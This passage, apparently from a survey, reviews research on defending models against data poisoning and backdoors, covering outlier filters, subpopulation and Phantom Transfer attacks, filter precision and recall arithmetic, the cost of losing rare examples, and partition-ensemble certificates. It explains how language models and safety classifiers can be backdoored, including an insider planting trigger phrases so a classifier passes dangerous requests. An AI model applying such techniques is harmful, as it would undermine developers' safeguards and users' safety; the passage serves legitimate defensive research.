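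They conclude that nobody can detect backdoors without assuming something about the clean data or the attack. Activation Clustering and its relatives assume that the network's representations separate poisoned examples from clean ones, and Qi and colleagues showed how an attacker can prevent this. Other defences assume that the trigger is small, which is false when the trigger is a hat, or that training on poisoned examples does not improve the model's performance on clean ones, which can be false for clean-label attacks. Partition ensembles assume that a model can do well using only features that appear in many examples.

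Khaddaj and colleagues then propose their own assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. They define strength as follows.

- **A feature** is anything that an example either has or lacks, such as cat ears or a trigger.
- **The output g(k)** is how strongly models favour the given label, on average, for examples with the feature when exactly k of the training examples have it.
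- **The strength s(k)** is g(k + 1) − g(k), the effect of adding one more training example with the feature.

In a successful backdoor attack, a trigger that had no effect on the model comes to control its output, so g must rise a lot. If g rose from −4 with no poisoned images to 6 with 500, the average strength would be 10/500, or 0.02 per image. The researchers assume that, at a chosen value of k, the trigger is stronger than any other feature that appears in the same number of examples. If a natural feature were stronger, they argue, it would make a better backdoor than the planted one, and there would be no reason for a defence to remove the planted one instead.

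They turned this into a filter.

1. Train a large number of models, each on a random half of the data.
2. Use the results to estimate how much the presence of each training example raises the models' output on every other example.
3. Search for groups of examples that raise each other's outputs the most.
4. Score each example by how often it appears in these groups, remove the highest-scoring 10%, and retrain.

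Khaddaj and colleagues proved that if the trigger is the strongest feature by a wide enough margin, and the estimates are accurate enough, the best group consists of exactly the poisoned examples. Finding that group takes far too long, so the working filter relies on many quick approximate searches, which the proof does not cover.

They tested the new filter in eight settings on CIFAR-10, with between 1.5% and 10% poison. The models classified between 11% and 76% of images with the trigger correctly without a defence, and 83% to 85% after filtering. In one setting with 1.5% poison, they classified 20% correctly both without a defence and after SPECTRE, 31% after Spectral Signatures and 85% after the new filter. Accuracy on images without the trigger fell by about 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points. Because the filter removes a fixed 10% of the data, it discards at least 8.6% of the clean training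 images when 1.5% of the dataset is poison.

The assumption failed at first in a setting with 5% poison. Models trained on half the data had already learned the trigger so well that one more poisoned image made no difference, which brought the measured strength close to zero. Training on 30% of the data instead solved the problem. But the researchers diagnosed it by looking at the models' output on images they knew to be poisoned, and a real defender would not know which images those were. The method also takes a lot of compute, since each experiment required training 100,000 models.

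It would not resolve the case of the red leads either, because if red leads were the strongest feature in the collection, the filter would target photographs with red leads regardless of who had uploaded them. The defender accepts losing some good data to remove a possible backdoor.

### Poisoning one group of examples

Some attacks need no trigger. In a subpopulation attack, for example, the attacker makes the model give wrong answers for one kind of natural input, such as photographs of people in a particular age group. This affects more inputs than a targeted attack, but far fewer than an availability attack. Jagielski, Severi and colleagues proved in *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020) that under certain conditions no algorithm can defend against subpopulation attacks.

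Their theorem concerns a simplified learner that meets these conditions:

- The data falls into k groups that do not overlap, and the learner knows which group each example belongs to.
- There are two possible labels, and the learner gives every member of a group the same one.
- It chooses that label by majority, using only the training examples from that group.

If n clean training examples fall into k groups, an attacker who adds at most n/k poisoned examples can leave the learner no better than a coin toss at choosing the right label for some group. The average group has n/k members, so the smallest has at most n/k. The attacker copies each member of the smallest group and gives the copy the opposite label. The group then has equally many examples with each label, and the learner cannot tell from the data which ones are genuine.

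The attack can succeed with very few poisoned examples if one group is rare. With 1,000 examples in five groups, the attacker never needs more than 200. If the smallest group makes up 1% of the population the data comes from, 20 are enough more than 99% of the time. A large and varied dataset is likely to contain many small groups, so variety also helps this attacker.

The theorem applies to some simple methods, such as classifying an example by its nearest neighbours. The researchers conjecture that it also applies to neural networks, but their experiments suggest that it applies only partly. Some groups were hard to attack, and no group's accuracy fell to zero even when the group had twice as many poisoned examples as clean ones. The theorem also does not account for human help. A developer with a carefully labelled test set that covers the affected group could notice the damage, but would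 have to know which groups to include.

Jagielski and colleagues also tested existing filters on networks trained to classify faces and film reviews. In the table, "damage" means the fall in accuracy on the group under attack.

| Data and filter | Poison removed | Share of all training data removed | Damage before filtering | Damage after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, Activation Clustering | 100% | 25.7% | 22.2 points | 18.8 points |
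| Faces, Spectral Signatures | 45.0% | 15% | 22.2 points | 29.0 points |
| Film reviews, Activation Clustering | 44.7% | 31.1% | 50.6 points | 47.7 points |
| Film reviews, Spectral Signatures | 13.3% | 15% | 50.6 points | 51.7 points |

On the face data, Activation Clustering removed all the poisoned examples, but the group's accuracy hardly recovered, probably because the filter also removed so much clean data. On the film review data, Spectral Signatures did slightly worse than deleting 15% of the examples at random.

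A trimmed loss method eliminated 48 points of damage to one group of faces but slightly increased the damage to another, from 24 points to 26. The method can fail when poisoned examples outnumber clean ones in a group. The model then fits the poisoned examples, so the clean examples have the highest loss and the method discards them.

### Phantom Transfer

Language models have given attackers another way to hide poison. Researchers had found that a model can pick up a preference from text with no obvious connection to that preference, which is called subliminal learning. For example, one model might be told to love owls and then write strings of numbers, and another model trained on those numbers would also come to like owls. This had worked only when both models shared a base model. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found a version that works between models with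 different base models.

The researchers started with Alpaca, a set of 52,000 instructions and answers for fine-tuning chatbots. They told a "teacher" model to love one of four targets (Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Joseph Stalin or the United Kingdom) and to rewrite the answers as briefly as possible. They then removed every example that mentioned the target or seemed to favour it. Most of what remained was ordinary, such as a one-line definition or a temperature conversion. For a clean control, the same teacher gave brief answers without being told to love anything.

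They used the results to fine-tune four "students", which were OLMo-2-13B, Gemma-3-12B, and the full-size and mini versions of GPT-4.1. They then asked each student 50 versions of a question about its favourite religion, president, leader or country. The attack success rate was the share of answers that named the target. When Gemma-3 was the teacher, the rate averaged 51% across the four students and four targets, compared with 0.25% for students trained on the clean control.

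Draganov and colleagues tried 11 defences that work on the data, including random deletion as a comparison. The table shows the six that they tested on all four students. They told one of the AI judges the target, how the attack worked and which model had written the data, and gave it examples of overt bias.

| Defence | Poisoned examples removed | Average attack success rate afterwards |
|---|---|---|
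| Deleting 10% at random | 10% | 56% |
| Removing examples with unusually frequent words | 4.1% to 5.1% | 52% |
| The same, with the clean control for comparison | 4.3% to 5.4% | 53% |
| AI judge that did not know about the attack | 0.1% to 1.2% | 53% |
| AI judge that knew exactly how the attack worked | 1.4% to 5.8% | 48% |
| Having another model paraphrase every answer | None | 36% |

The filters also removed clean examples. The basic word filter removed 3.6% of the clean control, almost the same share as it removed from the poisoned data. The judge that was not told about the attack removed 7.8% of the clean control, several times the share of poison it found. The filters were reasonable, though, since both basic versions removed all the poison from a dataset with a conspicuous trigger word. The fully informed judge also removed all the poison from two less obvious attacks, while discarding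 at most 0.07% of the clean examples.

Draganov and colleagues tested the other five defences only on GPT-4.1 mini. These were Activation Clustering, Spectral Signatures, SPECTRE, another outlier detector (Isolation Forest), and a classifier trained on known poison for the same four targets. The classifier reduced the success rate for Stalin to 0%, but every other combination of defence and target left a rate of at least 30%. This was not a full test of the outlier detectors, because they used representations from a general-purpose sentence model, whereas their designers had used a network trained on the suspect data.

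The removal rates were also low partly because of how the researchers prepared the data. Before applying any defence, they used GPT-5.1-mini to check every example for bias three times and discarded any example it flagged. The defender's judge was the same model, so it was bound to find little. A stronger judge might find more, but an attacker could also use a stronger judge to filter the examples.

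A more serious objection is that the main datasets were 100% poisoned. Most filters look for a suspicious minority, but these datasets had no clean majority to compare it with. It is also unclear what would count as finding the poison. The researchers counted every answer as poisoned because a biased teacher wrote it, but an answer such as a correct temperature conversion may have no effect on the student.

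In tests with mixed data, using Catholicism as the target and Gemma-3 as the student, the attack got weaker as the share of clean data rose. A set of 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples worked about as well as one with 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean, so the share mattered more than the number. Souly and colleagues had found that the number mattered more for their backdoors. The difference matters for partition ensembles because splitting a dataset at random leaves the share of poison in each part about the same. The success rate also depended on the type of instruction. It was above 50% with 5,000 poisoned answers to open-ended requests, such as asking for a story, but below 20% with the same number of answers to moderately open-ended requests.

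The best evidence that the attack can survive filtering in mixed data comes from a backdoor version. Half of its 50,000 examples were clean, and the other half were meant to make the model favour Catholicism when a question mentioned Reagan. The trigger still worked after the fully informed judge had filtered the data, and after another model had paraphrased it. However, an attacker who can add only a few pages to a huge web collection could not poison such a large share of the data, though someone who supplies a whole fine-tuning dataset could.

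The attack is also unpredictable. In a further test with 30 famous people as targets, the largest student, Gemma-3 27B, became at least 10 percentage points more likely to name the target in only 11 cases.

Testing the trained model could also reveal such an attack. When Gemma-3 had written the data, the poisoned students did worse on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. GPT-4.1 mini scored between 23% and 36% after poisoned training and 56% after training on the clean control. But the gap was much smaller when GPT-4.1 had written the data, and a real developer might have no clean control to compare with.

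Draganov and colleagues also audited the finished models. Petri, a tool in which one AI model questions another and a third assesses the conversation, gave poisoned and clean models similar scores. Asking the models directly about their preferences worked better. An AI judge flagged a model with the ordinary pro-Reagan poison in every test, but it also flagged the clean model in 30% of tests. Direct questions were much less effective on the backdoored models, which show their preference mainly when a question contains the trigger.

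## How much poison cleaning leaves and how much useful data it removes

An imperfect filter can still be worth using, because even an attacker who knows about it may not get every poisoned example past it. Its value depends on how much poison it leaves behind and how much clean data it removes. A stricter cut-off removes more of the poison (higher recall) but also more of the clean data (a higher false positive rate).

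### The arithmetic of rare poison

Precision is the share of removed examples that really are poisoned. For P poisoned examples, N clean ones, recall r and false positive rate f,

precision = rP / (rP + fN)

Suppose 250 of 100 million documents are poisoned, and a filter has 99% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate. It removes about 248 poisoned documents and leaves two or three. It also removes about 100,000 clean ones, so its precision is about 0.25%, or one poisoned document in every 400 removed.

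With a recall of 60%, the filter would remove 150 poisoned documents and leave 100, and it would still remove about 100,000 clean ones. Precision is a poor guide to safety because it would fall only from 0.25% to 0.15%, although 40 times as much poison would remain.

The 100,000 lost documents are only 0.1% of the dataset. A developer who wanted to keep them could pay people to check what the filter removed. At a minute per document, that would take one person most of a working year. But the reviewers would have to recognise the poison, and nearly everything they read would be harmless.

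The attacker can also plant more poison. For k poisoned examples to survive a filter with recall r, the attacker needs to plant k / (1 − r). Getting 250 poisoned documents past the weaker filter takes 625, and getting them past the stronger one takes 25,000. This assumes recall stays the same as the amount of poison grows. Filters such as Spectral Signatures find poison more easily when there is more of it, so the real number could be higher.

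### The rates that filters achieve

A false positive rate of 0.1% is optimistic for many filters. *TraceGuard* (2026) describes a filter of the same name for multimodal data, such as images with text. Across 19 poisoned datasets, the filter had an average recall of 98.4% and an average false positive rate of 5.4%. VDC, the rival with the highest recall, had an average recall of 46.9% and an average false positive rate of 23.0%.

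The filters that developers already use on web data are designed to remove poor-quality data, not poison. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested one such pipeline on computer code from Poison Fountain, a service that feeds faulty material to AI companies' web crawlers. They found made-up facts, misused functions or broken logic in 66.5% of the samples, but the pipeline passed 93.6% of them all, compared with 95.0% of real code. As a poison filter, it would have a recall of 6.4% and a false positive rate of 5.0%, which is barely better than deleting files at random.

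The same researchers studied text from "tarpits", tools that trap crawlers in endless generated pages, and found that a trivial change in punctuation raised the share that survived filtering from 16.4% to 91.9%. Zhang and colleagues found that Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, contained 564 distinct documents from three sites running tarpits, and that FineWeb, a published training dataset, contained one tarpit page.

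The table applies all these rates to the example of 250 poisoned documents among 100 million. It is only an illustration, because the filters were designed for different kinds of data and poison was much more common in most of the tests.

| Filter | Recall | False positive rate | Poisoned documents left | Clean documents removed | Clean documents removed per poisoned one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
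| Worked example | 99% | 0.1% | 2 or 3 | 100,000 | 400 |
| Worked example, lower recall | 60% | 0.1% | 100 | 100,000 | 670 |
| TraceGuard | 98.4% | 5.4% | 4 | 5.4 million | 22,000 |
| VDC | 46.9% | 23.0% | 133 | 23 million | 200,000 |
| Code quality pipeline | 6.4% | 5.0% | 234 | 5 million | 310,000 |

Checking 5.4 million documents at a minute each would take one person about 50 working years.

Recall also varies widely between attacks. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), a filter that removed unpredictable (high-perplexity) text caught 2.8% of one set of poisoned examples and none of another, with a false positive rate of at most 5%. It did badly because the poisoned text was more predictable than the clean text. A filter that removed high-loss examples also failed, because after some training on the poisoned data, nearly all the poisoned examples had a lower loss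 than the clean ones. Removing the lowest-loss examples would have worked much better, but a defender would have to know that in advance.

In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026), most of the filter settings tested found none of the 100 poisoned examples hidden among 5,040 clean ones. The poison looked like ordinary questions and answers on the right subject. In *Winter Soldier* (2025), where the researchers had not tried to disguise the poison, an off-the-shelf quality classifier rated every poisoned sample as low quality.

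### Why useful examples look like poison

Outlier filters remove unusual examples, including clean ones that may be the only examples of their kind. Losing these false positives can therefore do more harm than losing a random sample of the same small size, which would hardly matter.

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, treats each class of data as a mixture of subpopulations, such as different species of bird photographed from different angles. A few subpopulations are common and many are rare, forming a long tail. In a dataset of n examples, some subpopulations will appear exactly once. Such an example may represent a type that makes up about 1 in n future cases, so that learning it improves accuracy on those cases, or it may be an outlier that will almost never recur. With only one example of each, the learner cannot distinguish between them.

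Feldman works out how much a lone example is worth on average. If α is the frequency of a subpopulation, the value is

τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹]

where E is an average over the frequencies that a subpopulation might have. The chance that a subpopulation appears exactly once is proportional to α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹, so τ₁ is the average frequency of the subpopulations that do.

If 50,000 examples are drawn at random from 50,000 subpopulations with frequencies proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, about 17% of the examples will be the only one from their subpopulation. Each of these subpopulations has an expected frequency, τ₁, of about 0.47/n, where n is the number of examples, so together they make up about 8% of future cases (0.17 × 0.47). A learner that ignored these examples could still guess some of those cases correctly, and Feldman estimates that with ten classes it would lose about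 7 percentage points of accuracy.

The theory is about why neural networks memorise odd examples, but it also applies to filtering, because a network cannot memorise an example that a filter has removed. The theory assumes that the learner cannot work out the right label for a rare type from the rest of the data. A model that has already learned a lot from earlier training may be able to do so, and would then lose less from filtering.

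Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the theory on ImageNet by training 2,000 networks on random subsets, each with 70% of the images. For each image, they compared how often it was labelled correctly by networks that had trained on it and by networks that had not. For about 32% of the images, the difference was at least 30 percentage points.

Feldman and Zhang found that removing all the memorised images, a third of the dataset, lowered accuracy by about 3.4 points, while removing the same number at random lowered it by about 2.6. The memorised images therefore contributed more to accuracy than average, even though they included mislabelled images and useless outliers as well as unusual but valid ones. A loss of 3.4 points is small for a third of the dataset, but Feldman and Zhang also found 1,298 test images, out of about 50,000, for which a single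 training image made a significant difference. Removing that training image would make the model noticeably worse on photographs similar to the test image, but the change would not show up in the overall accuracy.

### What filtering costs in accuracy

Filtering sometimes barely reduces accuracy. In an early example, *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman, 2022) tested a method called EPIC on CIFAR-10. During training, EPIC repeatedly drops examples whose gradient (the change the example would make to the network) is unlike that of any other example in the same class. When the researchers adapted a network already trained on clean data, EPIC cut one attack's success rate from 86% to 1%, and accuracy stayed at about 95%.

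Cleaning reduced accuracy more when networks were trained from scratch. EPIC cut the success rate of a strong targeted attack from 45% to 1%, but accuracy fell from 94.95% to 90.26%. Against the same attack, accuracy was 92.99% with Spectral Signatures and 90.88% with Activation Clustering, and the attack still succeeded about one time in ten. These are old results on small photographs, but the contrast makes sense, since a network that already recognises most features should lose less accuracy when a filter removes some examples.

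More recent results for language models support the same conclusion. *GradSentry* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) also uses gradients, but scores each example by how widely its gradient spreads across different directions. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on four question-and-answer datasets, each poisoned in four separate ways, with 10% poison. GradSentry found every poisoned example in all 16 tests. The researchers also ran GradSentry and two clustering-based filters on clean data, because a developer seldom knows whether the data is poisoned. The table compares the three filters, with accuracy averaged over the 16 poisoned datasets.

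| Filter | Clean data removed when there was no poison | Accuracy after filtering the poisoned data |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 63.1% |
| GradSentry | 2.8% | 63.0% |
| GraCeFul | 20.6% | 62.4% |
| CUBE | 26.6% | 61.2% |

CUBE removed a quarter of the clean data, but accuracy fell by less than two points. Some individual results were much worse than the averages. GraCeFul removed almost half of one clean dataset, and in one of the 16 tests accuracy was nearly 8 points lower with GraCeFul than with no filter.

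GradSentry's perfect recall may not carry over to subtler attacks, because in every test the poison taught the model to add the same malicious link to its answers. Zhao and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack that mixed correct answers with the malicious ones. The filter still caught all the poison, but this attack used the same link.

Average accuracy is also a poor measure of the loss of rare examples. Panaitescu-Liess, Kaya and colleagues (2025), in *Like Oil and Water*, tested EPIC on data with known minority groups. One task was to decide whether the person in a photograph was blond, and blond men were the smallest group. The other was to tell water birds from land birds, and few of the water birds were on land. EPIC removed images from the smallest group at nearly the same rate as poison.

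The researchers then forced EPIC to keep every image from the rare groups, to see how much of the damage came from removing them.

| Data and attack | Worst group's accuracy, ordinary EPIC | Worst group's accuracy, rare groups kept | Overall accuracy, ordinary EPIC | Overall accuracy, rare groups kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, backdoor | 40.5% | 54.8% | 94.0% | 93.9% |
| Birds, backdoor | 55.8% | 59.0% | 95.0% | 95.5% |
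| Birds, subpopulation attack | 55.3% | 59.1% | 94.2% | 94.6% |
| Birds, targeted attack | 43.5% | 50.2% | 94.6% | 95.8% |

On the face images, the filter lowered accuracy for the worst-off group by 14 points without lowering overall accuracy. The evidence from the bird images is weaker, because the differences are no bigger than the variation between repeated runs. Keeping the rare groups' images hardly changed the success of the attacks, but the researchers could keep them only because they knew which images belonged to those groups and which were poison.

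A defender without that knowledge has trouble telling the two apart. Some methods try to help minority groups by giving more weight to the images that a first network gets wrong. On the faces, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues found that one such method picked out 96.7% of the blond men and 99.9% of the poison, but only 9.8% of the other images. The extra weight raised the backdoor's success rate to 97.7%, compared with 0.3% when the researchers stopped the method from choosing any poison.

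A trusted sample of clean data could help a filter learn what rare but valid examples look like, but it would have to be large or carefully chosen. According to *SAGE* (2026), one such filter did well when the trusted sample was 20% of the training data, but its accuracy fell from about 0.9 to 0.7 as the sample shrank towards 0.5%. A small random sample will also contain few minority examples, if any.

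### How few poisoned examples are enough

The case for an imperfect filter also depends on the leftover poison being harmless. Souly and colleagues give the best evidence on how much poison it takes to compromise a model. In their main experiment, 250 poisoned documents were enough and 100 were too few, whether the training text contained 6 billion tokens or 260 billion.

By that standard, the filter with 60% recall would defeat an attacker who planted 250 documents, since it would leave only 100, but 100 is not always a safe number. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, they needed 50 to 90 poisoned examples to make a language-switching backdoor work more than 80% of the time, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. In the curve that best fitted these results, the number of poisoned examples needed grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset's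 size, so it barely increases as the dataset grows.

The number of poisoned examples an attack needed depended much more on the learning rate, which controls how far each training step changes the model. With 1,000 examples, a higher learning rate reduced the number from 90 to 20. A level of poison that is safe in one experiment may therefore not be safe in a different training run.

*Poisoning Fine-tuning Datasets of Constitutional Classifiers* (Bowers, Ali and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic's research fellowship, found that even fewer poisoned examples were enough to compromise a safety system. The researchers studied classifiers that screen users' requests to a chatbot for dangerous content, and considered an insider who wants the classifier to let through any request that contains a secret phrase. About 32 poisoned examples were enough to do this reliably, whether the training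 set had about 8,000, 16,500 or 33,000 examples. On an internal Anthropic dataset, 32 examples made the backdoor work on 67 of 100 test requests, and 128 made it work on all of them, although the researchers ran each of those tests only once.

High recall would make the insider's attack harder to hide. To get 32 poisoned examples past a filter with 99% recall, the insider would have to plant 3,200, almost a tenth of the largest training set, and someone would probably notice. With 60% recall, 80 would be enough. Bowers and colleagues recommend limiting which employees can change the training data.

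Larger models may need even less poison. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned 24 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found that the larger ones learned harmful behaviour faster from very small amounts of poisoned data.

Poison that survives cleaning does not always produce a working backdoor. On one dataset in the GradSentry tests, GraCeFul missed between 35 and 39 of 340 poisoned examples, and the attack still failed every time. Later training can also weaken a backdoor. Souly and colleagues further trained their backdoored GPT-3.5 Turbo models to answer German questions in English, and about 100 examples cut the backdoor's success rate to below 30%. Similar training on a smaller open model brought the rate close to zero. But the researchers knew what the backdoor did and chose training data that opposed it. A developer who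 had not discovered the backdoor could choose such data only by luck.

### When clean data makes poison stronger

Adding clean data to dilute leftover poison made little difference to the attacks by Souly and colleagues, but it weakened Phantom Transfer. In some cases, dilution can make an attack work that would otherwise have failed. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, named this effect after the homeopathic belief that dilution makes a remedy stronger.

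In the main experiment, the researchers told a language model to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The 5,000 resulting lists contained no German words. A copy of the original model, Qwen3-8B, trained only on these lists never answered ordinary questions in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the same model had written for other users without the German instruction. After training on the mixture, the model answered in German 72% of the time when a question mentioned Michael, and never when it didn't. Training for longer on the 5,000 poisoned lists alone did not have this effect.

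The same pattern appeared in three other experiments. The first used old-fashioned bird names to make a model write like someone from the 19th century. The second used examples of a model gaming its tests, each with an instruction that said gaming them was the goal. It measured how often the trained model gave harmful or hostile answers when given that instruction. The third used images of handwritten digits that had a small patch and false labels.

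| Planted behaviour, tested with the trigger | Poisoned examples only | With clean examples |
|---|---|---|
| Answering in German | 0% | 72.0% |
| Writing like someone from the 19th century | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Giving harmful or hostile answers | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| Mistaking other digits for a 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

The experiment on harmful answers kept the total at 970 examples, so the mixture that gave 15.7% contained only a fifth as much poison as the set that gave 6.7%.

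Clarke and colleagues suggest an explanation. Every poisoned list has two features, the number task and the name Michael, and either could account for the German influence. Without clean lists, the model connects German with the task, so nothing happens when someone mentions Michael in an ordinary conversation. The clean lists have the task but no German influence, which leaves the name as the only explanation. In a simplified mathematical model, the strength of the backdoor is

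L = 1 / (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q·n_c))

Here nₚ and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one. The constants a and c measure how hard it is for training to connect the behaviour with the task and with the trigger, respectively. With the researchers' illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, L is about 3% for 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises L to 76%.

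The formula suggests that removing poison still helps. If a filter with 60% recall cut the 5,000 poisoned examples to 2,000, L would be 57%. A filter with 99% recall would bring L back to 3%. In the actual experiment with 100,000 clean lists, the model needed about 500 poisoned lists to learn the behaviour.

The effect undermines the practice of checking a batch of data on its own. A developer who trained a test model on only the 5,000 poisoned lists would have found nothing wrong, and might then have created the backdoor by mixing them with similar clean lists. Filters that look at examples one at a time could also miss the poison.

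The danger is probably greatest in fine-tuning, when a developer combines batches of similar data from several suppliers. The clean data usually had to resemble the poison. When Clarke and colleagues replaced the clean number lists with general instructions and answers, the model produced no German. When poison was very rare, adding more clean data weakened the backdoor again. They tested only small models and did not test training from scratch on web text.

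The effect also needs a feature that marks the poisoned examples. When the researchers deleted the names from all the number lists, German answers fell to 0% in all nine versions they tried. They suggest that developers could remove or standardise anything that identifies the source of a batch, such as a tag or a template, before mixing the batch with other data, but they have not yet tested this as a defence.

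## How voting ensembles limit the effect of each poisoned example

Suppose a developer trains ten models on the same dataset, which contains enough poison to plant a backdoor, and takes their majority vote. All ten learn the backdoor, so they all vote for the attacker's answer when the trigger appears. Starting each model from different random settings makes little difference, because the poison is in the data they share. Voting can even make the attack succeed more often. If each model independently gave the attacker's answer to 80% of inputs with the trigger, at least six of the ten would give it about 97% of the time.

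A vote protects against poisoned examples only if most of the models never train on them. The developer therefore has to control which examples each model trains on.

### Bagging as an empirical defence

Bagging, short for bootstrap aggregating, makes the models in an ensemble differ by training each on a random sample of the dataset. The samples are drawn with replacement, so each contains some examples several times and others not at all. In *Bagging Classifiers for Fighting Poisoning Attacks in Adversarial Classification Tasks*, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2011) proposed bagging as a defence against poisoning. They argued that poisoned examples are a kind of outlier, and earlier work had shown that bagging reduces the influence of outliers, especially if the sampling picks the most unusual examples less often. They tested it on a widely used spam filter and a system that detects attacks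 on websites. The results were promising, though the researchers called them preliminary.

Results like these cannot rule out a better attack. Ordinary bagging also exposes many models to each poisoned example. In the standard version, each model trains on a sample as large as the dataset, drawn with replacement, so any one example ends up in about 63% of the samples. With five poisoned examples, more than 99% of the models train on at least one. Some versions draw smaller samples without replacement, but the size usually recommended for accuracy is half the dataset, so a single poisoned example still reaches half the models.

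### Deep Partition Aggregation

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, gave each example to exactly one model. Their method works as follows.

1. Choose the number of parts, k.
2. Compute a hash of each example, which is a whole number that a fixed formula produces from the example's content. Divide it by k, and use the remainder to choose the part.
3. Sort the examples within each part and fix the random seed, the number that determines the random choices in training. The same part then always produces the same model.
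4. Train one model on each part, using nothing from the other parts.
5. Show each new input to all k models and return the answer with the most votes. If two classes tie, the one that comes first in a fixed list wins.

For images, Levine and Feizi used the sum of the pixel values as the hash. With 50 parts, an image whose pixels add up to 391,207 goes to part 7, because 391,207 divided by 50 leaves a remainder of 7.

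The formula does not have to be secret. An attacker who knows it can alter a few pixels to send a poisoned image to any part, but the guarantee already covers the worst case, in which every poisoned example reaches a different model.

### Deriving the certificate

Adding or deleting one example changes only one part of the training set. The other parts stay the same, so training on them produces the same models and the same votes. The model trained on the changed part may now give any answer. In the worst case, it switches its vote from the winner to the runner-up, which narrows the margin between them by two.

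Let A be the winning class, with n_A votes, and let B be any other class, with n_B votes. Let t_B be 1 if B would win a tie against A, and 0 if A would win it. After r insertions and deletions, A has at least n_A − r votes and B has at most n_B + r. A still wins if

n_A − r ≥ n_B + r + t_B

Rearranging this, and requiring it for every rival class, gives the largest budget that the ensemble can certify:

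r = ⌊(n_A − max(n_B + t_B)) / 2⌋

The maximum is over all classes other than A, and the half-brackets mean rounding down.

The argument also works in reverse, which is useful because the developer usually has only the dataset that may contain poison. If the vote on that dataset certifies a budget of 10, undoing up to 10 insertions or deletions would not change the answer. So if the attacker made no more than 10, the ensemble would have given the same answer without the attack. That answer may still be wrong, since models trained on clean data also make mistakes.

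Suppose 50 models classify a photograph, and 34 vote for "cat", 12 for "dog" and 4 for "deer". The table shows the worst an attacker could do to the two leading classes.

| Insertions and deletions | Fewest votes for cat | Most votes for dog | Winner if cat wins ties | Winner if dog wins ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34 | 12 | Cat | Cat |
| 5 | 29 | 17 | Cat | Cat |
| 10 | 24 | 22 | Cat | Cat |
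| 11 | 23 | 23 | Cat | Dog |
| 12 | 22 | 24 | Dog | Dog |

If cat wins ties, the formula gives (34 − 12)/2 = 11. If dog wins them, it gives (34 − 13)/2 = 10.5, which rounds down to 10. The ensemble cannot certify a budget of 12 in either case, but an attack with 12 poisoned examples might still fail, because each one would have to turn a different model from "cat" to "dog" on this photograph.

Even a unanimous vote of 50 models certifies an answer against at most 25 changes to the training data. Certifying it against 250 poisoned examples, the number Souly and colleagues needed for their attack, would take at least 500 models that all agree.

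### Replaced examples and changed labels

An attacker who replaces an example deletes the original and inserts a new version. The new version usually has a different hash and may go to a different part, so the replacement can alter two models and reduce the winner's margin by four votes. A certificate for 11 changes therefore covers only five replacements, plus one insertion or deletion.

By contrast, changing a label affects only one model if the hash ignores labels, because the image stays in the same part of the training data. The sum of pixel values is one such hash. The same vote then withstands 11 changed labels.

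If the developer trusts the images and doubts only the labels, every model can also learn from all the images without their labels. Levine and Feizi used this idea in a second version of their method, which certified far larger budgets. The table shows the largest budget at which certified accuracy was at least 50%, using the number of parts that gave the best result. MNIST is a set of 60,000 handwritten digits.

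| Dataset | Insertions and deletions | Changed labels |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 509 | 645 |
| CIFAR-10 | 9 | 392 |
| German traffic signs | 20 | 176 |

On CIFAR-10, the number of poisoned examples the ensemble can tolerate depends heavily on the type of attack. It tolerates only nine insertions among 50,000 images, and a developer who collects images from strangers could not rely on the much larger figure for changed labels.

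### Certificates and backdoors

The certificate also covers backdoors without a separate proof, because a photograph with a trigger is an input like any other. If the vote on that photograph is certified against 10 changes to the training data, an attacker who made 10 or fewer cannot have changed the answer.

However, as *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out, this protection depends on the trigger failing on models trained without poison. The tennis ball that Khaddaj and colleagues added to photographs fooled an unpoisoned classifier, so an ensemble might well certify "tennis ball" as its answer.

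### Why the position of an example cannot decide its part

It would be simpler to split 50,000 images by position, with the first 1,000 in part 1, the next 1,000 in part 2, and so on, but then a single added image could change all 50 parts. If an attacker adds an image at the start of the dataset, every other image moves down one place, so the last image in part 1 moves to part 2, the last image in part 2 moves to part 3, and so on. The proof that 49 of the models stay the same would no longer hold.

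In practice, most of the models would probably give the same answers, since only one image in each training set has been replaced. But a certificate has to hold for every possible attack, and the developer cannot prove that the answers would stay the same. Shuffling the dataset before splitting it can cause the same problem, even with a fixed seed, if adding one example changes the whole shuffle.

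Gosch, Chen and colleagues (*Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*, 2026) state the general rule that the part an item goes to must not depend on any other item the attacker might have changed, though it may depend on data the developer trusts. They apply this rule to networks of connected items, where an attacker might add or remove connections. They assign each connection to a part based on the descriptions of the two items it joins, which they assume the attacker cannot change.

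This rule explains an apparent exception in Levine and Feizi's work. To defend against attacks on labels, they sorted the images and assigned each one to a part by its position in the sorted list, which made the parts more equal in size. This is safe because such an attacker can change only labels, so the order of the images stays the same.

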